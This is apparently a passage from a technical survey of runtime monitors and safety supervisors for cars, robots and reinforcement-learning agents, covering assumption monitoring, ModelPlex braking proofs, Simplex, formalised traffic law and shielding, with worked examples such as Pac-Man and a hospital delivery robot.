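The monitor can check only the assumptions in its specification. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They found that researchers rarely state assumptions precisely enough to test. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and seldom stated their assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

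Those gaps matter for the cruise control because its belief "safe" summarises the distance to other cars, their speeds and perhaps the output of an image classifier. The monitor receives only that belief. If the classifier misses a stationary lorry, the monitor still receives *safe*, the driver's acceleration breaks no assumption, and the monitor raises no alarm.

Some monitors treat facts they cannot observe as unknown. *Give Me a Hand* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) describes one that is given information about which facts its sensors cannot tell apart. It has six possible verdicts instead of three, including one for a rule whose truth depends on something hidden. When it reports that a rule is satisfied or violated, a monitor with full information would give the same verdict. This approach handles known blind spots, but not a trusted sensor that wrongly reports a clear road.

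### Using the assumptions to reach a verdict sooner

A monitor can also use assumptions to draw conclusions about a rule. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (2021), give the monitor both the rule and a model of the system. After each observation, it considers every run of the model that fits what it has observed so far, and returns one of four verdicts:

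- *conditionally true*, if all of those runs satisfy the rule;
- *conditionally false*, if all of them violate it;
- *inconclusive*, if some satisfy it and some violate it;
- *out of model*, if no run of the model fits the observations.

The last verdict corresponds to the alarm in Ferrando and colleagues' work. The two conditional verdicts hold only if the model is right.

Their example is a water heater with the rule that whenever someone switches it on, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees. An ordinary monitor can never reach a verdict on this rule either. In the model, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater works and falls when it is off, and a fault switches the heater off for good. Suppose someone switches it on, and the monitor then reads 0, 20 and 10 degrees. Under the model, the drop can only mean a fault, so the water can never reach 100 degrees.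 The monitor therefore reports a violation, although it has no sensor for faults.

The same reasoning gives an early warning when there is a deadline. If the water must reach 100 degrees within seven steps and is still below 40 after four, it cannot get there in time even at 20 degrees per step. The monitor therefore reports the violation three steps before the deadline. This partly answers the worry that alarms come too late, because a robot may still be able to act in those three steps.

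This method needs more computation and depends more on the model. In its simplest form, it calls a model checker twice after every observation, on a problem that grows with the trace. Cimatti and colleagues replaced most of those calls with checks that take less computation, so the full model checker is called at most twice per run.

The dependence on the model is harder to remove. If someone tops up the tank with cold water, the temperature falls although nothing is broken. The readings still fit a run of the model in which a fault occurs, so the monitor reports a violation that has not happened instead of "out of model". It can detect a false assumption only when the observations fit no run of the model.

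### When the assumption is a probability

Many environment models contain probabilities, and no single event can contradict an assumption like "this move succeeds about three times in four". In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) design monitors that raise an alarm when the evidence against such a model becomes strong enough. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the engineer chooses, however long the system runs.

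The method works like gambling against the model. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets all of it on each event. It may choose any bet whose average payoff is at most 1 under every probability the model allows, so if the model is right, the stake does not grow on average. If the limit on false alarms is 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves left or right along a line of cells. The model assumes each move has a 65% to 85% chance of going the intended way. But a wind is blowing to the right, so moves in that direction succeed 95% of the time. Suppose a bet on each attempt to move right multiplies the stake by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Even with the highest success rate in the model, the average payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the monitor may use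 this bet. In the wind, the average is 0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.065.

At that success rate the stake grows by about 4.6% per attempt over the long run, and passes 20 after about 67 attempts. Lowering the limit on false alarms to 1% means waiting for a stake of 100, which takes about 103 attempts. A stricter limit always means later detection. The delay is acceptable when wind is slowly pushing a robot off course, but not when a driver is accelerating towards a lorry.

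Better betting strategies let a monitor detect errors in the model sooner. Some earlier monitors estimated the probabilities separately for each state, which requires many visits to the same state. Others combined all the evidence into a single score, which can make some errors undetectable. Kurečka and colleagues average over many betting strategies and let the bets depend on features such as the robot's position. In tests on 925 cases from 23 environments, their monitors detected errors sooner than the earlier ones and missed fewer. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) adds probabilities to the notation that Ferrando and colleagues use.

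### After the alarm

In the simulated crash, the monitor logged an error and the car drove on. Ferrando and colleagues say a deployed system should respond to an alarm by handing control to a human or a failsafe system, or by working out whether it is still safe, but they did not implement any of these responses.

The right response to a violated assumption depends on whether the violation is dangerous, and often it isn't. A driver who presses both pedals breaks an assumption but may cause no harm. Ferrando and colleagues left it to later work to tell dangerous violations from harmless ones, but their results suggest a partial answer. AJPF proved the property of the original cruise control without any assumptions, so a violation cannot affect that property and the car can ignore the alarm. The modified program fails without the assumption about safe acceleration, so the same alarm matters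 there. A developer could repeat the check with one assumption removed at a time and record which assumptions each property needs. This would not work for the rover if removing an assumption made the check run out of memory again.

Hinrichs and colleagues suggest that an alarm could switch on a monitor for the original property, or for a weaker one that is still useful. A monitor cannot determine whether the cruise control's property holds, but it could check that the car brakes within two seconds of conditions becoming unsafe. The monitor might need a record of events before the alarm, so the system would have to keep one continuously.

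A robot that follows a plan can make a new one when an assumption fails. *RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) generates monitors automatically from the planner's model, so the assumptions don't have to be written separately. In *RVPLAN* (2021), an earlier account of the framework, a violation updates the model of the environment and triggers a new plan. *Runtime Monitoring of Action Specifications for Replanning in Classical Planning* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025) extends this to the descriptions of the robot's own actions, using monitors to determine how and when to revise them. After the mast failed, for instance, the rover could stop making plans that assume the command to open the mast always works.

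An alarm that comes too late to prevent a failure can still reveal it. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (2022) describes "silent mission failure", in which a robot finishes its plan and its user believes it succeeded, although an assumption failed along the way. For example, a rover might photograph the ground with its mast down, and its operators could retake the pictures if they knew.

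A car at motorway speed has no time to make a new plan and cannot repeat the journey. When an assumption fails, the car needs a simpler controller that can take over at once and cope with whatever situation the car is then in. A proof that the controller can do this will rest on its own assumptions, for example about the brakes and the road surface.

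## Automated cars, braking proofs and traffic law

When a monitor on a moving car raises an alarm, the simplest fallback is to brake, but braking helps only if the car still has room to stop. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to use the safety proof to derive a monitor that reacts early enough.

AJPF cannot search continuous motion, so Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, and a logic whose programs can contain differential equations. They model a vehicle as a loop that repeats a program, α. In each round, the controller makes a choice, then the vehicle moves according to the laws of motion for at most ε seconds. The formula φ → [α*]ψ means that if φ holds at the start, ψ holds after any number of rounds.

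### How much room a car needs to accelerate

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a theorem of this form for wheeled robots, and on a straight road its condition works for a car too. Suppose a car at speed v is heading for a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at up to A and brake at B. In the worst case, it accelerates fully and the next decision comes ε seconds later. By then it has travelled εv + Aε²/2 and reached the speed v + Aε. Stopping from that speed takes a further (v + Aε)²/(2B). Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition for accelerating:

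gap > v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the braking distance at the current speed, and the second is the extra distance that one more round of acceleration requires.

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 10 m/s (36 km/h), can accelerate at A = 2 m/s² and brake at B = 5 m/s², and has a controller that makes a decision at least every ε = 0.1 s. If the car accelerates until the next decision, it can travel 1.01 metres, reach 10.2 m/s and need another 10.404 metres to stop, so the gap must exceed 11.414 metres. With a gap of 11 metres, the controller has to brake at once, and the car stops with a metre to spare. With one decision per second instead of ten, the required gap would be 25.4 metres. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) points out that ε is only an upper limit, so the proof also covers a controller that reacts faster.

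The proof shows that every round of the loop preserves the inequality gap > v²/(2B). While the car brakes, its braking distance shrinks by exactly the distance it covers, so the margin stays the same. The controller may accelerate only when the longer condition holds, which guarantees that the inequality still holds at the next decision. The car can therefore always stop in time, however long the trip. The proof uses symbols rather than specific numbers, so it covers every combination of speed, braking rate and reaction time.

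If the obstacle can move, the gap must also allow for how far it could travel while the car reacts and stops. A pedestrian who might walk towards the car at 1.5 m/s raises the figure in the example to 14.6 metres. The theorem also becomes weaker, because it guarantees only that the car never hits anyone while the car is moving. Someone may still run into it once it has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues note that such a vehicle could stop where others cannot avoid it, so they proved a stricter version that leaves others room to brake, provided that they react and brake at least as well as assumed.

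### From the proof to a monitor

In the model, the controller always applies the test and the brakes always deliver B. The software that drives a real car may be a neural network that nobody has verified, and its brakes may be worn. ModelPlex generates three monitors to cover the difference:

- The **controller monitor** checks each command before it reaches the engine or brakes. If the verified controller could not have given that command in the current situation, the car brakes instead.
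- The **model monitor** compares the latest measurements with the previous ones. If no run of the model leads from one to the other, the proof no longer covers the car.
- The **prediction monitor** checks whether the command could lead to an unsafe state before the next decision if the car departs from the model by up to a stated amount.

For a car on a straight road, the model monitor needs only a few lines of arithmetic. If a car at position x with speed v has acceleration a for t seconds, its new speed should be v + at and its new position x + vt + at²/2, with t no greater than ε.

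ModelPlex derives such checks from the statement "some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one". A car's computer could not evaluate this statement directly, because it involves loops and differential equations, so the theorem prover simplifies it in advance, leaving the parts it cannot prove for every case as ordinary arithmetic. At runtime the monitor inserts the measured values into this arithmetic, which in effect completes the proof for the current journey. Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the vehicle started safely and every pair of successive measurements has passed the model monitor, the vehicle is still in a safe state.

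The controller monitor reacts while braking can still prevent a collision. The obvious alternatives would give an alarm too late, since a monitor for "no collision" would report a violation on impact, and one for gap > v²/(2B) would report it when the car could no longer stop in time.

Real measurements never match the equations exactly, so a monitor without tolerances would trigger the fallback constantly. Mitsch and Platzer add the expected sensor error and disturbance to the model before generating the monitors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to vehicles whose sensors measure only part of the state.

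### The same car on ice

Suppose the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 1 m/s². At 10 m/s, 11.5 metres from an obstacle, the controller monitor still permits acceleration. The car starts braking a tenth of a second later and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. With the correct value of B, the formula would have required 53 metres.

The model monitor detects the error because the speed falls by only 0.1 m/s in the first tenth of a second of braking, when it should fall by 0.5 m/s. But the fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing. An earlier alarm is unlikely if the car has been cruising, because driving at a steady speed gives almost no evidence of how well the tyres would grip. The car would need other evidence, such as the road temperature or a slight slip of the wheels.

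The prediction monitor would help only if the engineers had allowed for ice. If the stated deviation includes braking as weak as 1 m/s², the car keeps 53 metres of clear road ahead at 36 km/h, even on a dry summer day. Mitsch and Platzer state that nobody can guarantee safety without some limit on how far reality departs from the model. The engineer has to choose that limit, and a large one makes the car slow and hesitant.

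In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a highway car can avoid collisions even when its braking power and reaction time vary during the trip. The proof covers one lane with another car ahead or behind, and it assumes a known minimum braking power. From the proof they derived conditions that can serve as a runtime monitor or as a specification to check a neural network against in advance. They used the specification to map every unsafe choice of two networks trained in a simulator.

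This work also showed that the simulator supplied with the case study did not follow the case study's written specification. Prebet and colleagues tried to repair the inconsistencies but still found numerous counterexamples. A network trained in such a simulator learns to drive in an environment that differs from the one in the proof.

### Simplex and the aviation standard

The idea of pairing an unverified controller with a simple, trusted one is older than ModelPlex. Lui Sha described it in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw (2008) dates to 2001. In Sha's Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the system, while a baseline controller has fewer features but can keep the system safe. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches control to the baseline controller when necessary.

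The decision module only has to determine whether the baseline controller could still recover from the state that the advanced controller's command leads to, not whether the command is a good one. For the car, the baseline controller applies full braking and can recover from any state in which gap > v²/(2B). The decision module uses the longer condition to decide when to switch, because meeting that condition guarantees that the car will still be in a recoverable state at the next check.

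Engineers have to prove that the baseline controller keeps the system safe from every recoverable state, and that the decision module always switches before the system leaves those states. They don't have to prove anything about the advanced controller, so it can be as complicated as they like. Simplex protects the car against faulty software, but both controllers usually share sensors, brakes and tyres. Ice changes which states are recoverable, so a decision module that still uses the old value of B switches too late.

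*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) describes a variant that replaces the advance proof of the baseline controller with more extensive checks at runtime. This lets engineers use a more capable fallback than plain braking, even one that is hard to verify. The guarantee then depends on the runtime checks finishing in time and using a correct model of how the vehicle moves.

Aviation has a standard for the same arrangement, called run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents it as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. A safety monitor observes the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is not working correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. The standard's examples include a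 system that prevents crashes into the ground and an autopilot based on machine learning. An aircraft cannot simply stop in the air, so its recovery function has to be a manoeuvre such as a climb or a forced landing.

NASA traces the first edition, published in 2017, to its own research on small drones with several monitors. Two monitors can command incompatible manoeuvres, so the researchers added a component they called the "Moral Compass", which determines when protecting the aircraft takes priority over the mission and when protecting human life takes priority over the aircraft. It is a small ethical policy, much like the ranked concerns of the BDI aircraft.

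### Giving numbers to the words of a statute

A car can avoid every collision and still run a red light, so engineers also have to express traffic law in a form that a monitor can check. In the best-known early attempt, published in 2017, Albert Rizaldi and colleagues wrote three German overtaking rules in temporal logic, verified them in the theorem prover Isabelle and monitored cars against them, according to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021). In their method, an engineer first writes a rule with undefined terms such as "safe distance", then defines each term using positions and speeds. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) follows the same two steps.

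German law says that a driver must generally keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. The first step gives

□(follows → gap > d),

where d is the safe distance. The second step has to say what d is. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model for self-driving cars that *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies formally, takes the distance the rear car needs in the worst case and subtracts the front car's shortest stopping distance. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the rear car has the values used above, the first figure is 11.414 metres. If the front car can also brake at no more than 5 m/s², it needs at least 10 metres to stop, so d is 1.4 metres. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it may stop in 6.25 metres, and d rises to 5.2. The statute does not say how hard "suddenly" is, so the engineer's choice makes the legal distance almost four times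 as long.

The formula also has to account for the word "generally". If another car cuts in, the driver behind is too close through no fault of their own. In their 2020 formalisation of German motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues give that driver a fixed time to restore the gap. Such a rule needs a logic that can express deadlines, such as metric temporal logic, in which ◇[0,3] means "at some moment in the next three seconds". *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into this logic. Automatic translation would save a lot of work, but somebody would still have to check each formula against the law.

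A Chinese rule shows how much can change on the way. Article 38(3) of the road safety regulations forbids vehicles to pass a red light, but lets those turning right pass if they do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, give a version in signal temporal logic, which is designed for quantities such as speed and distance:

| In the article | In the formula |
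|---|---|
| Vehicles may not pass a red light | Within 2 metres of the stop line or junction, the car's speed falls below 0.5 m/s within three seconds |
| Vehicles turning right may pass | A car turning right exceeds 0.5 m/s within two seconds |
| They must not hinder others | The line above applies only if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres |

Sun and colleagues explain that the added constants make the law less vague and that users can change them. The formula's structure matters more than the constants. Under the formula as printed, a car can crawl through a red light at 0.4 m/s without violating the rule, because the formula does not refer to crossing the line. It also requires a car turning right to start moving, whereas the article only permits the turn. If a pedestrian is in the way, the formula imposes no requirement on the turning car, although the article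 forbids the turn in that case. Another formula may cover the pedestrian, but this one does not express the article.

### Enforcing the rules in a simulator

REDriver enforces such formulas on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It sits between the module that plans the car's path and the module that turns the path into commands. Because it checks the planned path against the predicted movements of other road users, it can act before a violation happens.

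The check produces a robustness number, which measures how far the plan is from breaking the rule. Under a speed limit of 90 km/h, a plan that peaks at 85 has a robustness of 5. Zero or less counts as a violation. When robustness falls below a chosen threshold, REDriver calculates which part of the plan affects it most and changes that part. In the paper's example, a car approaching a red light would be 8.15 metres from the stop line after six seconds. The rule applies within 2 metres of the line, so the robustness is 6.15. Because this is below the threshold of 10, REDriver moves that point of the path back by 7.7 metres.

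Sun and colleagues proved that each repair increases the robustness. They did not prove that the repaired plan obeys the law or that a car can drive it, because REDriver treats the planner as a black box and ignores how the car's position, speed and acceleration depend on one another. It also assumes that the sensors are accurate. The guarantee is much weaker than ModelPlex's, but it covers many more rules.

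The team tested REDriver in simulated scenarios that an earlier tool had generated to make Apollo break the law. They ran each scenario 100 times. The table gives the share of runs in which Apollo 7.0 violated the traffic-light rules of Article 38.

| Threshold | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | 60% | 82% | 55% |
| 0.0 | 27% | 74% | 59% |
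| 0.7 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 19% | 76% | 61% |

REDriver reacts too late when its threshold is low and changes plans that were already lawful when it is high. It altered 3% to 8% of the planned paths at a threshold of 0.7 and 17% to 52% at 1.2. Its main check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average.

The improvement at the first two junctions is large, though the violations there were not the kind most people would expect. Apollo was too cautious and stopped at a green light when it had room to pass, and REDriver made it drive on. At the T-junction, the violation rate hardly changed because heavy traffic often led Apollo to issue an emergency stop, which overrides REDriver by design. That priority is sensible, since avoiding a collision matters more than keeping traffic moving.

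Across the wider set of traffic laws, REDriver enforced 7 of 14 provisions. The team counted a provision as enforced if the car complied in more than half of the runs. They attribute the 7 failures to the simulator, which did not carry out commands such as switching on the fog lights.

### When a car should break a traffic rule

Suppose a child runs into the road 8 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s. Even if the car brakes immediately at 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop and hits the child at about 4.5 m/s. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid line separates it from the car. A monitor that treats the line as an absolute prohibition would block the swerve that could save the child, just as Arkin's governor would block a shot at gunmen on the steps of a mosque. A fallback controller that can only brake would also rule out the swerve, however well it had been verified.

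Some exceptions are part of the law, like the right turn at a red light. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* includes these in the condition of the rule, so a car that uses one does not break the rule. The case of the child is different. Many legal systems excuse a driver who broke a rule to prevent a greater harm, but a court decides that afterwards by weighing the particular circumstances. No statute lists those circumstances in advance, so a programmer cannot copy them from the law.

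Engineers therefore rank the rules. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a hierarchical rulebook that lets a car break a lower-ranked rule to avoid a collision. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, also covers justified violations and planners that relax lower-priority rules. If avoiding collisions ranks above obeying lane markings, the car crosses the line. If a cyclist is coming the other way, the planner has to compare two possible collisions, which requires some measure of how bad each would be.

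A strict ranking also causes problems in ordinary driving, because every manoeuvre carries some risk of a collision. If even the smallest reduction in that risk took priority over obeying lane markings, the car could cross a solid line just to leave a little more room beside a parked van. The designer needs a threshold below which the risk does not count, like the 1.5 metres in Bremner and colleagues' robot, but the law does not specify one.

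Sometimes a traffic rule is inconvenient but nobody is in danger, as when a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid line. Human drivers usually go round it. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a vehicle to put itself in a minimal-risk state, which usually means stopping safely, if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. This works well for the van because the car can wait for an answer. In the case of the child, there is no time to ask, so somebody has to settle the ranking before the car sets out.

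## Supervisors for agents that learn

Engineers often train a robot's decision-maker instead of writing it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns a policy, which gives an action for every situation. Unlike a BDI agent, a trained policy usually contains no beliefs or plans for a model checker to inspect.

A proof about a learned policy has to cover an enormous number of situations. A small Pac-Man maze with 97 food pellets has up to 2⁹⁷ (about 1.6 × 10²⁹) combinations of eaten and uneaten pellets, before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. The proof also covers only the policy that the engineers checked, and if the agent keeps learning in use, every update produces a different policy. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, points out that some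 properties may be impossible to check again every time the agent learns.

Engineers can penalise forbidden actions during training, but this only makes the agent less likely to choose them, and the agent must be retrained whenever the rules change. The alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and have a separate supervisor check the agent's actions.

### Filtering the policy's options

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) proposes placing a supervisor just before the policy in the agent's control loop. At each step, the supervisor receives the current situation and the possible actions, removes the unlawful ones and passes the rest to the policy, which picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Arkin's governor, by contrast, vetoes an attack after the controller has chosen it.

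A theorem prover called SPINdle uses defeasible deontic logic to work out which actions are lawful. Deontic logic has an operator O for obligation, so O(¬p) means that p is forbidden. "Defeasible" means that a rule applies unless another rule overrides it, so a programmer can add an exception without rewriting the original rule. For example, Arkin's prohibition on attacking cultural property had no exception for a building that fighters are using, and someone could add one in a single line of this logic.

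Rules are usually more abstract than actions. "Do not eat ghosts" does not mention moving north, so the supervisor also needs rules of the form "x counts as y", which philosophers call constitutive norms. In Pac-Man, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is on the square to the north or next to that square. SPINdle combines this rule with the prohibition and derives that moving north is forbidden. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it forbids the move even though the ghost might move away.

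### Pac-Man on a vegan diet

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets and loses the game if a ghost catches him. After eating either of two power pellets, he can eat ghosts for a while, earning 200 points for each. The supervisor's "vegan" rule forbids eating any ghost, and its "vegetarian" rule forbids eating the blue ghost but not the orange one.

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested two policies, running 1,000 games for each combination of policy and rule. The "hungry" policy had learned to hunt edible ghosts, and the "safe" policy had learned to avoid ghosts at all times.

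| Policy | Rule | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Safe | none | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

With the hungry policy, the vegan rule cut the number of ghosts eaten from 1.74 per game to 0.043. The average score fell by about 400 points, mostly because Pac-Man could no longer earn points by eating ghosts. He won as often as before. SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per decision.

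An earlier team had trained Pac-Man to avoid eating ghosts and reduced the number eaten to 0.03 per game, so in this simple game the supervisor was no more effective than training. Its advantages are that an engineer can change the rules without retraining the policy and can use the prover to see which rules forbade an action.

The supervisor logged every position in which Pac-Man had no lawful action. In nearly all of them, he was in a passage with edible ghosts closing in from both ends. Once in 2,000 games, a single ghost trapped him in a dead end. Neufeld and colleagues proved that he has a lawful action in all other positions of the vegan game.

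The logs from an early trial also showed that Pac-Man could eat the blue ghost without breaking the rule as written. If he and the ghost enter a power pellet's square together, the ghost becomes edible only as he arrives. The supervisor had checked the situation before the move, when the ghost was not yet edible.

### Lawful steps into a dead end

In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) identifies two weaknesses of this supervisor. An action that is lawful now may make a later violation unavoidable. When no lawful action exists, the policy has to choose among unlawful ones without having learned to predict what violations they will lead to.

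Steps that each obey the rules can still lead to a violation. For example, a hospital delivery robot moves at most one square per minute. The corridor leads to three ward squares in a row, W1, W2 and W3, and no robot may be in the ward from minute 6 onwards. At minute 1, the robot is in the corridor and a parcel is waiting on W3.

The robot reaches W1 at minute 2, W2 at minute 3 and W3 at minute 4, then returns to W2 at minute 5. The supervisor has permitted every move because the robot was never in the ward after the deadline. The robot can now only stay on W2 or move to W1 or W3. All three are in the ward, so it will still be there at minute 6, after the deadline. The mistake was the move to W3, two minutes before the supervisor could detect a problem.

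Neufeld and colleagues tried to solve the same problem in Pac-Man by adding a rule that kept him away from the power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become edible. He ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of his games. The squares he could no longer enter created new dead ends where ghosts could catch him. The policy also had no information about the ban, so when its preferred move led to a power pellet, its next best option was sometimes to stand still, and he could wait there until a ghost arrived. The team concluded that the supervisor would benefit from being able to plan ahead.

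### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute which states are safe before the agent starts. They treat the rule as a game between the agent, which tries to keep it, and the environment, which tries to force a violation. A computer marks every state that breaks the rule as lost, then repeatedly marks any state from which the environment can force the agent into a lost one, until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can keep the rule forever. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of this region.

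For the hospital robot, the calculation works backwards from minute 6:

| Minute | Corridor | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | lost |
| 5 | safe | safe | lost | lost |
| 6 | safe | lost | lost | lost |

When the robot is on W2 at minute 3, the shield blocks the move to W3, because W3 is lost at minute 4. The robot can wait on W2 for one minute, then must leave. It never gets the parcel, but no robot that started at minute 1 could have fetched it lawfully.

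A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions, as the normative supervisor does, or replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. If the shield replaces actions, the policy may never learn to stop proposing unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training. In either case, as with Simplex, the guarantee does not depend on the policy, so the policy can keep changing.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and a water tank. The shielded agents never broke their rules, and most of them learned faster than unshielded ones. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once opened or closed, must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, which from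 93 would leave room for only one more. Computing this shield meant solving a game with 602 states and took less than a second.

### What a shield has to assume

The shield needs a finite-state model that covers everything the environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their method and say it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the environment. The model can omit anything that does not affect the rule, so a shield for vegan Pac-Man could ignore the 97 food pellets, which removes most of the possible states. But the relevant variables can still cause a state explosion, and a new rule requires solving the safety game again, whereas the normative supervisor can accept new rules while the agent runs.

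Suppose a hospital bed can block the robot's way for one minute. If the model omits the bed, the robot may wait on W2 until minute 4, meet the bed and still be in the ward at minute 6. If the model includes the bed, the robot has to start back from W2 at minute 3. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, any event outside the model counts as a win for the agent, so the shield guarantees nothing after the environment violates an assumption.

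Including too much in the model can stop the robot from doing its job. If the model lets the bed block the way indefinitely, however unlikely that is, the robot may never enter the ward. Engineers have therefore built probabilistic shields, which allow a small risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual kind gives no guarantee about the total risk, because it judges each action separately. Two actions with a 6% risk each are both within a 10% limit, but their combined risk is 11.6%.

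Heck and colleagues also proved that no probabilistic shield can always keep the risk within the limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. In their counterexample, a robot is sent left or right with equal probability, and each side has a shortcut that is certain to break the rule. If the limit on violations is 50%, a robot that takes the shortcut only on the left stays within it, and so does one that takes it only on the right. To avoid interfering with either robot, a shield must permit both shortcuts, but then a third robot can take the shortcut on whichever side it lands and break the rule every time. The shield observes only which side the robot is on, so it cannot distinguish the three robots.

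The designer therefore has to decide which safe behaviour to give up. Heck and colleagues propose shields that start strict and permit more as they process records of earlier runs, while keeping the total risk within the limit. In their experiments, these shields blocked much less than other safe shields, but they could need very large records.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from samples and build the shield for the worst values that fit the data. Suppose a robot has made a turn 20 times without slipping. The simplest estimate of the chance of a slip is zero, but the 95% interval they use runs up to 17%. After 1,000 turns without a slip, it runs up to 0.4%. A full shield needs such an interval for every relevant action and outcome, and all the intervals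 must contain the true probabilities at the same time, so each one is wider than in this example.

They compared their shields with ones built on the simple estimates, in three environments, including Pac-Man. The shields built on simple estimates often exceeded the permitted risk when samples were few. The new shields stayed within it, but with few samples they were very cautious or could not be built. Each safety measurement used only 15 games, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment. The proof guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the risk stays within the limit, provided the agent works in the environment the samples came from. If a floor becomes slippery later, the intervals are wrong. The betting monitor of Kurečka and colleagues could detect such a change.

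### When every action breaks a rule

An event outside the model can put an agent in a lost state, where a shield cannot help it. The agent then needs a way to choose among violations. For each possible action, the normative supervisor counts the rules the action would comply with and subtracts the number it would break. It passes the actions with the highest score to the policy.

This is crude because every rule counts the same. A minor breach of two rules scores worse than a grave breach of one, and a programmer who splits a rule in two unintentionally doubles its weight. The BDI aircraft avoids this by ranking its concerns. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the Pac-Man supervisor with weak constraints, which are rules that a solution may break for a penalty. The solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty, so a designer can penalize some violations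 more than others.

The count also doesn't cover what happens next. When the hospital robot is on W2 at minute 5, each of its three options breaks the one rule about the ward, so they tie and the policy chooses among them by reward. If another parcel has appeared on W3, the robot goes deeper into the ward.

A contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only once a rule has been broken, can settle such ties. Traffic law has many of these. For example, drivers must not hit parked cars, but a driver who does must stop and leave a name. The robot could have a duty to move towards the exit if it is in the ward after the deadline. Staying on W2 or going to W3 would then break two rules, while going to W1 would break only one, so the supervisor would choose W1.

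Such duties are hard to express in logic. In a standard puzzle, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Murdering gently is still murdering, so a simple deontic logic implies that Smith ought to murder Jones. Neufeld and colleagues chose defeasible deontic logic partly because it handles these cases. They say the temporal logic used for shields cannot express them properly.

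One test of this added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must be standing still. In one logged position, with an edible ghost on either side, moving east or west and stopping all broke the vegan rule against eating ghosts. With the new duty, the supervisor recommended only stopping. The example is silly, but it shows that the supervisor can still give useful instructions when compliance is impossible.

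### Building the norms into training

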